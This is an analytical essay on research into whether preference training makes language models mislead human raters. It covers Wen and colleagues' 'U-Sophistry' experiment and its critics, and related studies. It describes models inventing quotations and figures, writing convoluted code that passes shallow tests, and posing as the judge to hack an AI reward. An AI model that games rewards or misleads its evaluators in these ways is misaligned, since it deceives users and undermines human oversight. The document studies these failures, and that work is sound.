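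Wen and colleagues used labels that didn't depend on a language model's opinion. For the reading questions, three to five people with no time limit had decided which option was correct. A program had to pass every test to count as correct, and each problem had an average of 34 tests. It is much harder to get a wrong answer past such labels, but a program may still fail on a case that no test covers. On a question with two options, a model can also guess the right one and then defend it with a bad argument. A rater who rejects that argument and chooses the other option is counted as mistaken, even if the objection is sound.

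Researchers can estimate how much errors in the gold labels matter by having independent experts recheck a random sample of each model's answers. The sample should include answers labelled correct as well as those labelled wrong. If the experts recheck only the answers on which raters and the gold label disagreed, they will miss every wrong answer that raters approved and that was also labelled correct.

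## An experiment with reading questions and programs

The experiment by Wen and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, had most of the safeguards described so far. Raters judged answers from a preference-trained model and from the exact version it was trained from, without knowing which model had written which answer. Every answer had a gold label. In all three versions of the experiment, approval rose after preference training while correctness barely changed, and the raters made more mistakes.

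The researchers call this effect "U-Sophistry"; the U is for "unintended". In earlier studies, researchers had mostly made models misleading on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive people or by fine-tuning it on malicious code. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a common form of preference training could make models misleading unintentionally.

### Two tasks and three rewards

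The reading task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Wen and colleagues kept only the correct answer and the most popular wrong answer from each question's four options. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems, and the model had to write a Python program that passed every test.

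The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. For the reading task, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on 531 answers with arguments from an earlier study of debate. For programming, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on solutions to 2,148 problems. These two SFT models were both the reference models and the starting points for reinforcement learning, so the comparison avoids the mismatch between OpenAI's SFT baseline and InstructGPT's actual starting point.

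The reading model went through this training twice, in separate runs with different reward models. The "general" reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons made by visitors to Chatbot Arena. The "task-specific" model was trained on 8,525 examples in which people with no time limit judged an answer to a reading question and the argument for that answer.

No large collection of human verdicts existed for the programs, so the researchers wrote a rule to imitate the raters. Because raters in a pilot had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, the rule rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem. The simplest tests were the two that the most sample programs from the reference model could pass. In the study, this reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two raters' verdicts and higher than the 0.49 between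 actual correctness and the raters' verdicts. The rule was therefore a good stand-in for the raters and, like them, it checked only easy cases.

### Raters, time limits and pay

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each judged ten practice arguments. The researchers dropped people with very low accuracy, particularly those who simply agreed with the model, and kept 35. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept 10. They dropped people whose explanations looked like ChatGPT's work or who had been careless, for instance by rejecting a program after giving it badly formatted input.

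In the main study, readers saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide. That is much too short to read 3,700 words, so they had to search the passage for whatever seemed relevant. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. The interface blocked copying, which made it harder to get the answer from ChatGPT.

The researchers assigned questions to raters at random and never showed anyone the same question twice, so a rater who had worked out the answer while judging one model couldn't use it when judging the other. Raters saw only one answer at a time.

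Raters gave their verdicts on the five-step confidence scale. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. The programmers' pay also depended on their confidence:

| Stated confidence in the verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

A programmer with no idea whether a program worked would earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" verdicts, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities.

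In each setting, the researchers drew 200 of the 250 questions from those that both models got right or both got wrong. This gave them about 100 pairs of wrong answers to compare, but they had to reweight the verdicts to estimate the models' ordinary performance. For example, if the models differed in correctness on 40% of all questions, the 50 sampled questions of that kind would count for 40% of the result instead of 20%. If approval rose by 15 points on those questions and by 4 on the rest, the reweighted rise would be 8.4 points, compared with 6.2 without reweighting.

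### More approval and more mistakes

The first three rows of the table give the published results. The last two come from the formulas for recovering false and true approvals from totals, assuming that correctness did not change.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
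| False positive rate where both models were wrong | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Implied change in false-approval share (points) | +8.4 | +10.8 | +14.4 |
| Implied change in true-approval share (points) | +1.0 | −4.8 | about 0 |

On this assumption, wrong answers account for nearly all of the increase in approval with the general reward and all of it in the other two settings. With the task-specific reward, raters approved fewer correct answers than before, but the increase in approved wrong answers was larger than that drop.

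Wen and colleagues describe correctness across the experiment as barely increasing. With the general reward, they report that it fell by 1.8 points, which changes the rise in false approvals to 9.3 points and the rise in true approvals to 0.1. Each point gained in correctness would take half a point off the rise in false approvals and add half a point to the rise in true ones. A gain of 2 points in programming, for example, would leave a rise of 13.4 points in false approvals and 1 point in true ones. Correctness would have had to rise by almost 29 points to remove the increase in false approvals from the programming results, and by almost 22 points with the task-specific reward.

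The totals also give a rough estimate of the false positive rate for all wrong answers. According to a re-analysis on ICLR Blogposts, correctness with the general reward was about 52% before training and 50% after. About half of the answers were therefore wrong, so the 9.3-point rise in the false-approval share means that the false positive rate for all wrong answers rose by about 17 points. This is a large increase, but smaller than the 23.5 points on the restricted set. The same re-analysis found 35% correctness for the programming reference model. If that figure hardly changed with training, the false positive rate for all wrong programs rose by about 22 points, slightly more than the published 18.3 points.

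With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. If about half of the trained model's answers were correct, raters must have approved its wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than its right ones. With the reference model, they had approved right answers about 14 points more often than wrong ones. The 95% margin of error around 58.5% is at least 6 points, so the raters may have been only slightly worse than chance, but it is hard to argue that they could still tell right answers from wrong ones.

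The baseline for programming is different because most of the programs were wrong. Someone who rejected every program unread would have misjudged about 35% of them. After spending more than nine minutes on each program, the raters misjudged slightly fewer than that with the reference model (31.3%) and clearly more with the trained one (45.7%).

The approval results are the least certain. If each answer received one verdict, a difference in approval between two sets of 250 answers has a margin of error of about 9 points, and reweighting can widen it. The 6.0-point rise could therefore be chance, and the 9.4-point rise only just exceeds the margin. The false positive rates are based on fewer answers, about 100 per model, so their margin is about 13 points, but all three increases exceed it.

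Raters also became more confident in some of their mistakes after the model was trained. On the reading task, they more often gave 100% confidence to wrong answers. On the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, even though claiming certainty paid better. Wen and colleagues suggest that the programmers knew how hard the problems were and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

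### Were a few raters responsible, or did they try less hard?

A few easily misled raters could have caused the increase, so the researchers compared each rater's error rate on the two models. The error rate was higher after training for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. A paired t-test, which estimates how likely an average change at least this large would be if training had no effect, gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming result is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but it comes from only ten people, nine of whom got worse.

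These individual comparisons are noisy. If the readers shared the work equally, each judged only about seven answers from each model in a setting. Nobody saw the same question twice, so a reader might by chance have had harder questions for one model than for the other. Random assignment should even this out across the group.

The evidence suggests that raters put no less effort into judging the trained model's programs than the reference model's. They spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the reference model's, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the trained model's. On the reading task, people used the full three minutes for both models. Wen and colleagues count this as equal effort, but because everyone reached the time limit, we can't tell whether they would have spent longer on one model, or how carefully they used the time.

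### Training on correct answers instead

Wen and colleagues also trained control models with the true reward. The reading model earned a reward only if it chose the correct option, and the programming model only if its program passed every test. Raters then judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness went up this time, so the training method could improve the models when it rewarded correct answers. Approval rose slightly in one task and fell in the other, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This is good evidence against the idea that any extra reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more convincing.

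The reading control is limited because its reward depended only on the chosen option, so training did not encourage the model to write better arguments. Raters generally found its arguments unconvincing and often ticked "unsure", which counted as a rejection. That would keep false approvals low even if the raters were no better at spotting errors. The comparison shows that false approval depended on rewarding the argument, but it can't show what would have happened with a reward that judged arguments accurately. The programming control doesn't have this problem, because its reward covered the entire program. In that control, raters became more confident and their confidence matched the truth more closely.

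### How the wrong answers got through

Both reading models invented evidence. The reference model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to its answer, while raters found the trained model's inventions more convincing.

One question was about the possible effect of redirecting funds towards open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. Both models chose the wrong option, that publishers would receive more money. The reference model gave a loose explanation in which publishers somehow gain by no longer charging readers. The trained model produced what looked like long quotations from the passage, with named researchers and figures such as $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. A rater agreed with the trained model and cited the statistics. The figures were not real, and they concerned benefits to national economies, not publishers' income. In three minutes, a rater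 may notice that an argument contains numbers but does not have time to look for each one in the passage.

The trained model could also mislead raters by selecting real details from a text. When asked whether the Belphins in a science-fiction story were robots or an alien race, both models wrongly answered "an alien race" and quoted from the story. A rater noticed that the reference model's quotation did not rule out robots. The trained model had gathered several details suggesting that the Belphins came from beyond Earth, and its rater accepted them as sufficient evidence.

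The reference model's answers often contained contradictions. One began with arguments for option A and ended with arguments for option B, which gave the rater an obvious reason for doubt. The trained model's answers supported one option throughout, and their errors tended to be in a single step of an otherwise orderly argument. On a question about "hybrid" journals, which make some articles free and charge for others, the trained model's answer was that authors can pay to make an article open access and that the journals therefore follow "green" practices. The conclusion doesn't follow, but a rater called the logic reasonable. The reference model's answer described hybrid journals as a mix of "gold" and "green", and its rater pointed out that this contradicted the option the answer supported.

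The raters' tests often missed errors in the programs. A wrong program from the reference model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but one from the trained model could pass all of the rater's tests, usually three to five. In one problem, a driver's winter tyres wear out after a fixed number of days of use, whatever the temperature. The trained model's program counted the freezing days, divided by the life of the tyres and rounded up. It ignored the order of the days, which matters because the tyres also wear on warm days between cold ones. It passed three of the rater's tests but only 44.7% of the full set. The reference model's program failed the rater's first test and passed 34.2% of the full set.

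The programs also became harder to read. Wrong programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions, which divide a program into named steps, and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate routes through a program's branches and loops. In a problem about fitting points onto two parallel lines, the reference model's program was clear enough that a rater saw a missing condition without running it. The trained model's program had confusing nested conditions. The rater gave up on following it, wrote three tests and approved it when all three passed. That program passed 32.6% of the full tests, while the one the rater rejected passed 58.1%.

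Training also removed mistakes that experienced programmers look for first. In a problem about giving change to people in a cinema queue, the reference model's program checked the banknotes of the two previous people even when there weren't two people ahead. Raters spotted this quickly. The trained model's program checked the position in the queue before checking those banknotes, and it passed five tests despite being wrong in other ways.

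Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector, but it was little better than chance at telling flawed programs from sound ones in this experiment. The detector was a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. They adapted it from earlier work on "sleeper agents", which are models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a hidden trigger appears. For sleeper agents, the probe gave a flawed program a higher score than a sound one about 99% of the time. One possible reason for the gap is that a sleeper agent has learned two distinct ways of behaving, which a probe can tell apart, while a model that has only learned to pass simple tests may produce its right and wrong programs in the same way.

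### Explanations that remain

The gold labels rule out better answers as the main cause of the rise in approval. Raters saw one answer at a time, so there was no order effect within pairs. The restricted false positive rate excludes the errors that training fixed, so its increase on the reading task must come from the arguments or the raters.

It is harder to rule out completely that raters recognised the models, because the researchers did not report asking them to guess which model had written an answer. A rater who judged several arguments with long quotations might have learned to recognise that style. But a rater who favoured a model would presumably favour its correct answers too, and the true-approval share rose by only 0.1 points with the general reward and apparently fell with the task-specific reward. These results also count against the possibility that raters loosened their standards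 in general. The evidence isn't conclusive, because chance could hide a rise of several points in true approvals in a sample of this size.

Style could well be part of the cause. Wen and colleagues did not adjust for length or formatting, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations alone made people trust answers more. Raters who approved a wrong answer because of its style would still be mistaken, but in that case the model might have learned a single impressive format rather than how to defend each wrong answer. An editor could help separate these possibilities by adding real but irrelevant quotations to the reference model's arguments.

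In programming, wrong programs may have received some of the extra approval because they came closer to working. Training rewarded passing simple tests, and doing better on those tests has some value even if a program still fails an unusual one. Comparing the average share of the full tests that each model's wrong programs passed would help settle this.

Screening the raters could have biased the results either way. Removing people who agreed with everything left a more sceptical group than the public, so ordinary users might approve even more wrong answers. But the practice round may have favoured people who were good at catching a particular kind of error. If the practice answers had contradictions and obvious bugs like the reference model's, the chosen raters would have caught that model's errors more easily, and the contrast with the trained model would look larger than it would for other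 people. Half of the programmers left at this stage, so the effect could be substantial.

The researchers did not vary the time limits or the raters' expertise, and they list the lack of raters with different abilities as a limitation. A reader with an hour could check every quotation, and an expert with the full set of tests would reject the tyre program at once. The measured rates therefore apply to experienced people working in a hurry, as many of those who supply ratings for preference training do.

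The human study can show that these trained models' wrong answers were more convincing, but not that preference training usually has this effect. Whether the finding applies more generally depends on how the researchers trained the models. The re-analysis on ICLR Blogposts found that the training program had cut most of the reading passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer.

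## The dispute over how that experiment's models were trained

A model that can't find the right answer can still learn to argue better for a wrong one. A careful human study will then find that evaluators approve wrong answers more often, but this won't show that training favoured persuasion over accuracy.

A model in this position has a fixed p in the formula for approval, p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. Suppose p is 50%, and raters approve 60% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones. If training makes every argument sound better and adds 15 points to both rates, approval rises from 52.5% to 67.5% with no change in correctness. With p fixed, almost any training run that raised approval would look like exploitation.

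Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll think something like this happened to the reading models of Wen and colleagues. Their re-analysis, published on ICLR Blogposts in 2026, began as an attempt to extend the experiment from human feedback to AI feedback. They reran the original code with the general reward model and reproduced the published training result, in which the reward model's score rose while accuracy fell slightly. They did not repeat the human study. Both sides therefore agree on the training result but disagree about its cause.

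### What the models could see

The critics first noticed that each of their trained models gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The SFT model that Wen's team had released chose B in 88.5% of cases, which the team hadn't known. If the correct options are evenly split, a model that always picks B gets half the questions right, however good its arguments are.

A possible reason is that the code cut off each story after a fixed number of tokens, which Chandna and colleagues give as 482. That is about a tenth of the length of an average story and less than an eighth of what Llama 2 can take in. They showed GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to settle the question. GPT-4o judged that it didn't for about 86 to 88% of the questions. GPT-4o isn't a perfect judge, but it picked the correct option over 90%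 of the time when it had the full story.

Based on these figures, a model that got every answerable question right and guessed the rest would score about 56 or 57%. Clues in the wording of the options might allow a slightly higher score. The starting model already scored about 52%, so training could have added only a few points of accuracy.

The reward models had even less information, because they scored each answer and argument without seeing any of the story. The task-specific one was also trained without the stories, so it could learn which arguments tended to accompany correct answers, but not whether a quotation was real. Inventing evidence therefore carried little risk of a lower score, which may be why the trained model produced long made-up quotations about the economics of open-access journals.

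The programming models lost less of their prompts. These were limited to 384 tokens, which cut off the problem description in roughly 30% of cases by one of the critics' counts and 35% by another. The programs also had to fit into 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest this cap may have pushed the model towards dense code, which raters found harder to follow. Still, the model saw the whole problem most of the time, and its reward came from running the program on two real tests. The critics would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect on programmers.

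Researchers could check this with the existing programs. If the cap caused the dense code, the trained model's programs should cluster just below 384 tokens. If cut-off descriptions caused the misleading programs, the rise in false approval should be much smaller on problems whose descriptions were not cut off.

### The rerun with full stories

For their corrected version, the critics gave both the model and the general reward model the full text of each story. Most of these stories are too long for Llama 2 to process at once, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts about 128,000 tokens. They also changed the prompts so that the model had to reason before giving its answer, rather than answer first and then defend it.

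Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward model's score rose with it. The trained model divided its answers fairly evenly between A and B. In this run, Chandna and colleagues found no sign of what they call reward hacking, in which the score rises while accuracy falls.

The result is good evidence that the missing text had lowered accuracy, but the 23-point gain may overstate what preference training usually adds. The new starting model scored no better than chance even when given the full story, which the critics attribute mostly to limited work on its supervised fine-tuning. Some of the gain may therefore be basic reading skill that a better-tuned model would have had from the start. A model already close to its best would have less accuracy to gain, so training would push it more strongly toward other ways of raising its reward.

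Besides changing the order of reasoning and answer, the new prompts describe a checker that marks whether each quotation appears word for word in the story, and they include an instruction to the reward model not to trust quotations that fail. Wen's original models were trained without such a checker. Invented quotations were one of the main ways those models misled people, so the checker could reduce them even if nothing else had changed.

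Each run took about three days on eight high-end GPUs, and the critics could do only one at a time. They did not test every change separately, and they tested only the general reward model. They see no reason the task-specific one would avoid the same problems, which is plausible, since it also worked without the story.

### Does missing information explain the whole result?

Chandna and colleagues write that the reward hacking in the original training was "entirely due" to the cut stories and the reward model's missing context, but their follow-up experiment doesn't support a claim that strong.

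The critics followed up with an ablation, an experiment that removes one change to see its effect. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts, but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. The table compares this run with the others.

| Model and prompts | Story | Accuracy | Did the score rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Cut for the model, hidden from the reward model | about 52% → 50% | Yes |
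| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Cut for the model, hidden from the reward model | Not much above 50% | No |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Full for both | 49% → 72% | No |
| Llama 2, original prompts | Full for both | Not tested | Unknown |

The critics' best evidence is the comparison between the two Llama 3.1 runs, which differed only in whether the model was given the full story. The model learned to answer when it had the full story, but did barely better than guessing when text was missing.

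But cutting the stories again did not bring the reward hacking back, as it should have if missing text were the whole cause. Something about the new model or the new prompts had already removed the pattern, and the critics did not find out which. They argue that the original result is fragile either way, since it would disappear with a different model or a modest change to the prompts. That is a fair criticism of how widely the result applies, but it does not show that missing text caused all of the reward hacking.

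Running Llama 2 on the full stories with the original prompts could settle this, but most of the passages are too long for the model. Researchers could approximate that test by using only the shortest stories, or by giving the model the part of each story that contains the answer.

Part of the disagreement also comes from how each side defines reward hacking. The critics count it only if accuracy falls, while Wen and colleagues count any case where the score improves significantly and correctness doesn't. Accuracy fell by only about 2 points in the original experiment, so whether that result meets the stricter definition depends on a very small change. If the score rose in the ablation while accuracy stayed near 50%, the looser definition would still count it as reward hacking. The missing text might then explain more of the original result than the ablation first suggests, but the critics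 could no longer say that the hacking had disappeared.

Nearly all the extra approvals that people gave in Wen's reading study went to wrong answers. This is another difficulty for the view that the model simply became better at arguing for whichever option it picks, since such a model should also win more approval when it is right. The pattern could be chance, or invented evidence may help wrong answers more, because right answers often have real evidence to support them.

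### The original researchers' reply

In response to the criticism, Wen's team said they had not asked the model to deceive anyone, fine-tuned it on deceptive examples or written a reward that favoured deception. They said they had deliberately used a flawed reward to see whether flawed supervision would lead a model to mislead people.

They also defended cutting long inputs, saying it is common in popular training libraries, including trlx, which they had used. They added that the largest laboratories have the resources to train on long texts, but many other developers may not. They said hiding the passage from the reward model was meant to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. In their view, whether a misleading behaviour counts as intended is a matter of degree.

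The argument about hurried raters is somewhat persuasive, because people often rate answers about a legal case or a scientific paper that they haven't read, and a reward model trained on their ratings learns from those uninformed choices. But the experiment gave its reward model less help than the raters it was meant to imitate. The raters in Wen's study had three minutes and a copy of the passage, so they could look up at least one suspicious quotation, whereas the reward model could not look up anything. Wen's team also cited earlier studies in which judges had not read the whole story. Chandna and colleagues reply that judges in that work had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

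The defence of truncation is weaker. A developer short of computing power might well trim long inputs, but one who noticed that most questions had become unanswerable would presumably fix the problem. The experiment could also have cut less from the stories, since Llama 2 had room for far more of each one, and Llama 3.1, which accepts longer inputs, came out a couple of months before the paper.

The reply also describes the experiment as a "model organism", a system that researchers deliberately build to show a problem so that they can study it. Such research is respectable and can establish that a failure is possible. However, Wen and colleagues had presented their experiment as closer to a field observation. They said that the misleading behaviour they found, unlike that in earlier studies, came from "standard, innocuous practices". If the missing text was part of the design, their experiment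 differs much less from those earlier studies.

### What the paper disclosed

An appendix table in the paper by Wen and colleagues gives some indication of these limits, although Chandna and colleagues say the paper doesn't mention them anywhere. The table lists the inputs for every stage of training. For the task-specific reward model, these are the question, the answer options, the chosen answer and the argument, but not the passage. A careful reader could therefore have worked out that this reward model judged arguments without the passage.

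That reader would not have learned much more from the table. For the general reward model, it describes the Chatbot Arena training data but not the input the model received when it scored reading answers. For the reading model, it lists only the question and options, although the code also supplied the beginning of the story. The main text describes each example as a passage with a question about it, so many readers would have assumed that "question" meant both. Neither the table nor the text mentions that the code truncated stories or programming problems. The critics are therefore right about truncation but only partly right about the missing passage.

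### What the rerun leaves open

The rerun measured accuracy and the reward model's score, but not whether people found the new model's wrong answers more convincing. The critics say that a model would probably have to exploit the reward model before it could exploit people, and they take the absence of reward hacking as a sign that it wouldn't exploit people either. But a model can become more accurate and more persuasive in the same run, and both changes would raise its score. Measuring accuracy would not reveal the increase in persuasiveness.

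The corrected model still got 28 questions in 100 wrong. Suppose raters had approved 47% of its wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards, about the same rise as in Wen's study. Approved wrong answers would still have fallen from about 24 in 100 questions to 20, because the model made far fewer mistakes. Users would be better off overall, even though the remaining mistakes would be harder to catch. Only a study with human raters could show whether this happened, and no published study appears to have repeated the original with full stories.

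Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. But they doubt that Wen's experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on paid annotators' judgments with a working pipeline. That doubt seems justified for the reading task. The programming result is more secure, because they found milder problems there and did not rerun it.

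Later work with an AI judge suggests that a model can learn such tricks even when no information is withheld from it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Both models saw the whole problem. Accuracy rose from just under 66% to about 73% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text in which the model pretended to be the judge or another participant. The judge's own explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

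A person would probably notice a solution that includes its own verdict, so this experiment can't show how often human raters would be fooled. It does show that a model with real room to improve can improve first and exploit the judge later. The exploitation started sooner when the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. A reward model that can't see the story is an even weaker judge, so it makes sense that Wen's reading models learned to persuade without improving first.

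### Showing that the model could have improved

If approval rises but correctness does not, researchers need evidence that correctness could have risen before they interpret the result. The simplest check is to give a capable person or model exactly the text that the trained model will receive, after any cutting, and count how many questions they can answer. Researchers can also tally how often the model picks each option, which takes a few minutes and would have revealed the preference for B before anyone hired a rater.

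As another check, Kenton and colleagues trained a copy of the model on gold labels, and it reached about 77% accuracy. That is a reasonable estimate of what the model could have learned, so a lack of ability can't explain the fall in accuracy under the AI judge. Wen's control, trained with the true reward, also became more accurate. But if it was given the same cut stories, it could have gained only a few points on the reading task, so its improvement doesn't show that the model could have become much more accurate.

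Researchers also need to know whether the reward model scores right answers higher than wrong ones. They can test this with pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, with arguments of similar quality. If the right answer scores higher only half the time, training on those scores does not favor accuracy, even if the model has everything it needs to answer correctly.

Sorting the questions by type can also help show why a model invents references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), a preregistered study, used 900 questions of three kinds. Some asked for well-known sources, some for real but obscure ones, and some for sources that don't exist. A model that invents references only because it can't recall the real ones should do so at about the same rate for obscure and nonexistent sources. If the reward had taught it to invent them, the two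 rates should differ, because when a source doesn't exist, an honest answer says so.

Across all the questions, the rate of invented references rose from 4.8% before the later stages of training to 56.7% after them, but the increase was not concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted. The models might have invented references because training rewarded it, or because they had learned to follow instructions and the instructions asked for sources. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could prove the cause.

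Looking only at Wen's answerable questions would not make the reading result reliable. If the test stories were cut like the others, only about 30 of the 250 questions were answerable, too few to measure a change in false approval. The model would also still have the habits it learned from unanswerable questions in training.

A better experiment would train four models from the same starting point, with the same prompts. Two would get full stories and two would get cut ones. In each pair, one model would be trained with a reward model that has the story, and the other with a reward model that does not. Human raters would then judge all four. If the critics are right, false approval should rise much less when the model and the reward model both have the full story. If it rises just as much in that case, and accuracy rises too, then missing text was not the main reason people were misled. The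 original human study took about 150 hours of raters' time, so the cost would be substantial, but a well-funded laboratory could afford it.

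## Studies that checked raters against known answers

Few studies besides the experiment by Wen and colleagues combine human raters, gold labels and closely matched models. But several others check people's verdicts against known answers, and they show other reasons why people might accept more wrong answers after a model's training, or judge its answers less accurately.

### Wrong answers in place of no answer

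Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BLOOM, which an open scientific project built. Some were raw models. Developers had tuned the others to follow instructions or hold conversations, in several different ways. The questions came from five tasks:

- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
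- unscrambling anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- naming the most populous city within a given distance of another city
- answering multiple-choice science questions, some of them at graduate level
- transforming information, for example by shortening the talks in a conference schedule and moving everything else forward

The researchers phrased each question 15 ways and collected about 4.2 million answers. A program sorted these into correct, wrong and "avoidant". Avoidant answers included refusals, excuses and any other text that didn't answer the question.

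The tuned models were right more often than the raw ones, but they also gave more wrong answers because they avoided far fewer questions. Suppose a raw model gives 22 correct answers, 28 wrong ones and 50 avoidant ones, while the tuned version gives 46, 44 and 10. Accuracy has more than doubled, but the share of failures that are wrong answers rather than avoidant ones has also risen, from 36% (28 of 78) to 81% (44 of 54). Zhou and colleagues call this tendency "ultracrepidarianism", an old word for giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about.

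The term "avoidance" makes the raw models sound more cautious than they were. Most of their avoidant output was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, which is unhelpful but unlikely to mislead. A larger share of the tuned models' avoidant output was an explicit "I don't know". That is an improvement, but it was too rare to make up for the overall drop in avoidance. The models also didn't avoid hard questions much more than easy ones.

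No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy, even on the easiest questions, so a user couldn't trust an answer just because the question was simple.

### How often people accepted the wrong answers

In a separate study, S2, Zhou and colleagues tested whether people would catch these errors. Participants recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, marked each model output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Most were not experts in the subjects.

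Participants typically mistook between 10% and 40% of wrong answers for right ones, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*. The rate was reliably low only for easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are quick to check. Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more of the answers to them, even though the models made more mistakes on those questions.

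José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, went further than the results when he concluded that "humans are not able to supervise these models." Even at the top of the range, participants accepted fewer than half of the wrong answers. Some of the questions were on graduate-level chemistry, and people who knew the subject or had time to look things up might have done much better.

The article plots these errors against difficulty but doesn't compare raw models with tuned ones, so S2 can't show that tuning made wrong answers more convincing. People may still accept more wrong answers from the tuned models, simply because those models give more of them.

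### Which pairs of models match

Nine of the tuned models have a raw counterpart with the same size and pretraining. The rest differ from the raw models in more than one way.

| Raw model | Tuned model | What the tuning included | Exact pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BLOOMz | Supervised fine-tuning on many tasks | Yes, in six sizes |
| LLaMA 2 | LLaMA 2 Chat | RLHF and several kinds of safety training | Yes, in three sizes |
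| GPT-3 davinci | text-davinci-001 and -002 | Supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and the best model outputs | No |
| GPT-3 davinci | text-davinci-003 | RLHF | No |
| GPT-3 davinci | GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 | RLHF by an undisclosed method, safety training and filters | No |

BLOOMz had no preference training, yet it also avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers, so supervised fine-tuning can evidently produce this pattern on its own. The LLaMA 2 pairs do include preference training, but combined with supervised safety training and context distillation. Without a model from partway through this training, there is no way to tell which part caused the change.

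Raw GPT models also gave more wrong answers as developers used more computing power to train them, so a comparison between the smallest GPT-3 and GPT-4 mixes the effects of tuning and scale.

The wording of the questions may also have hurt the raw models' performance. Zhou and colleagues used the same natural phrasings for every model and found that some raw models had abilities that only carefully chosen prompts brought out. Better prompts might therefore close part of the gap. Even the largest BLOOM pair isn't perfectly matched, because the team compressed BLOOMz to fit it on one machine and ran BLOOM through an outside service.

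The study is good evidence that training after pretraining, taken as a whole, replaces non-answers with wrong answers, but it is weak evidence about preference training in particular. To measure the effect of preference training, the researchers would have needed each family's SFT model and a version of S2 that compared people's errors in judging the SFT model's answers with their errors in judging the final model's.

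### Right answers that people struggle to check

A model can become harder to judge even if its training never rewards it for pleasing anyone. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and school maths problems. They used reinforcement learning to train a model, rewarding it only when its final answer matched the known one. The model got much better at the problems, but its written solutions grew longer as it worked out each answer in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible.

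The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution, using solutions from the start of training, step 3,000 and step 7,000. Raters were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training, especially for problems the model often got wrong.

The main human study involved 75 raters and 15,983 judgments, a little over 200 each. Every rater saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from each version of the model, so changes in how often the model was right could not affect the raters' scores directly. The researchers limited each rater to four hours of work to reduce learning and fatigue. They paid raters for finishing the task and didn't tell them whether their verdicts were correct. They excluded four raters who did no better than chance.

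The fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that raters approved more wrong solutions. When half the solutions are right, raters' accuracy is:

accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

Suppose raters start with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, which gives an accuracy of 80%. Accuracy falls to 65% if they begin to reject half of the correct solutions, and also if they begin to approve half of the wrong ones. Only the second change, a higher FPR, would be a sign of exploitation, but Kirchner and colleagues report accuracy without separating the two rates.

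Rejected correct solutions could well explain much of the fall in accuracy. The instructions asked raters to judge the whole solution, while the gold label depended on the final answer. A rater who reasonably rejected an incomprehensible solution with the right final number would therefore be marked wrong. The instructions also told raters to guess if they ran out of time, which would have happened more often with longer solutions. More guessing would lower accuracy even if nothing in the text misled raters.

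### Training a model both to help and to deceive

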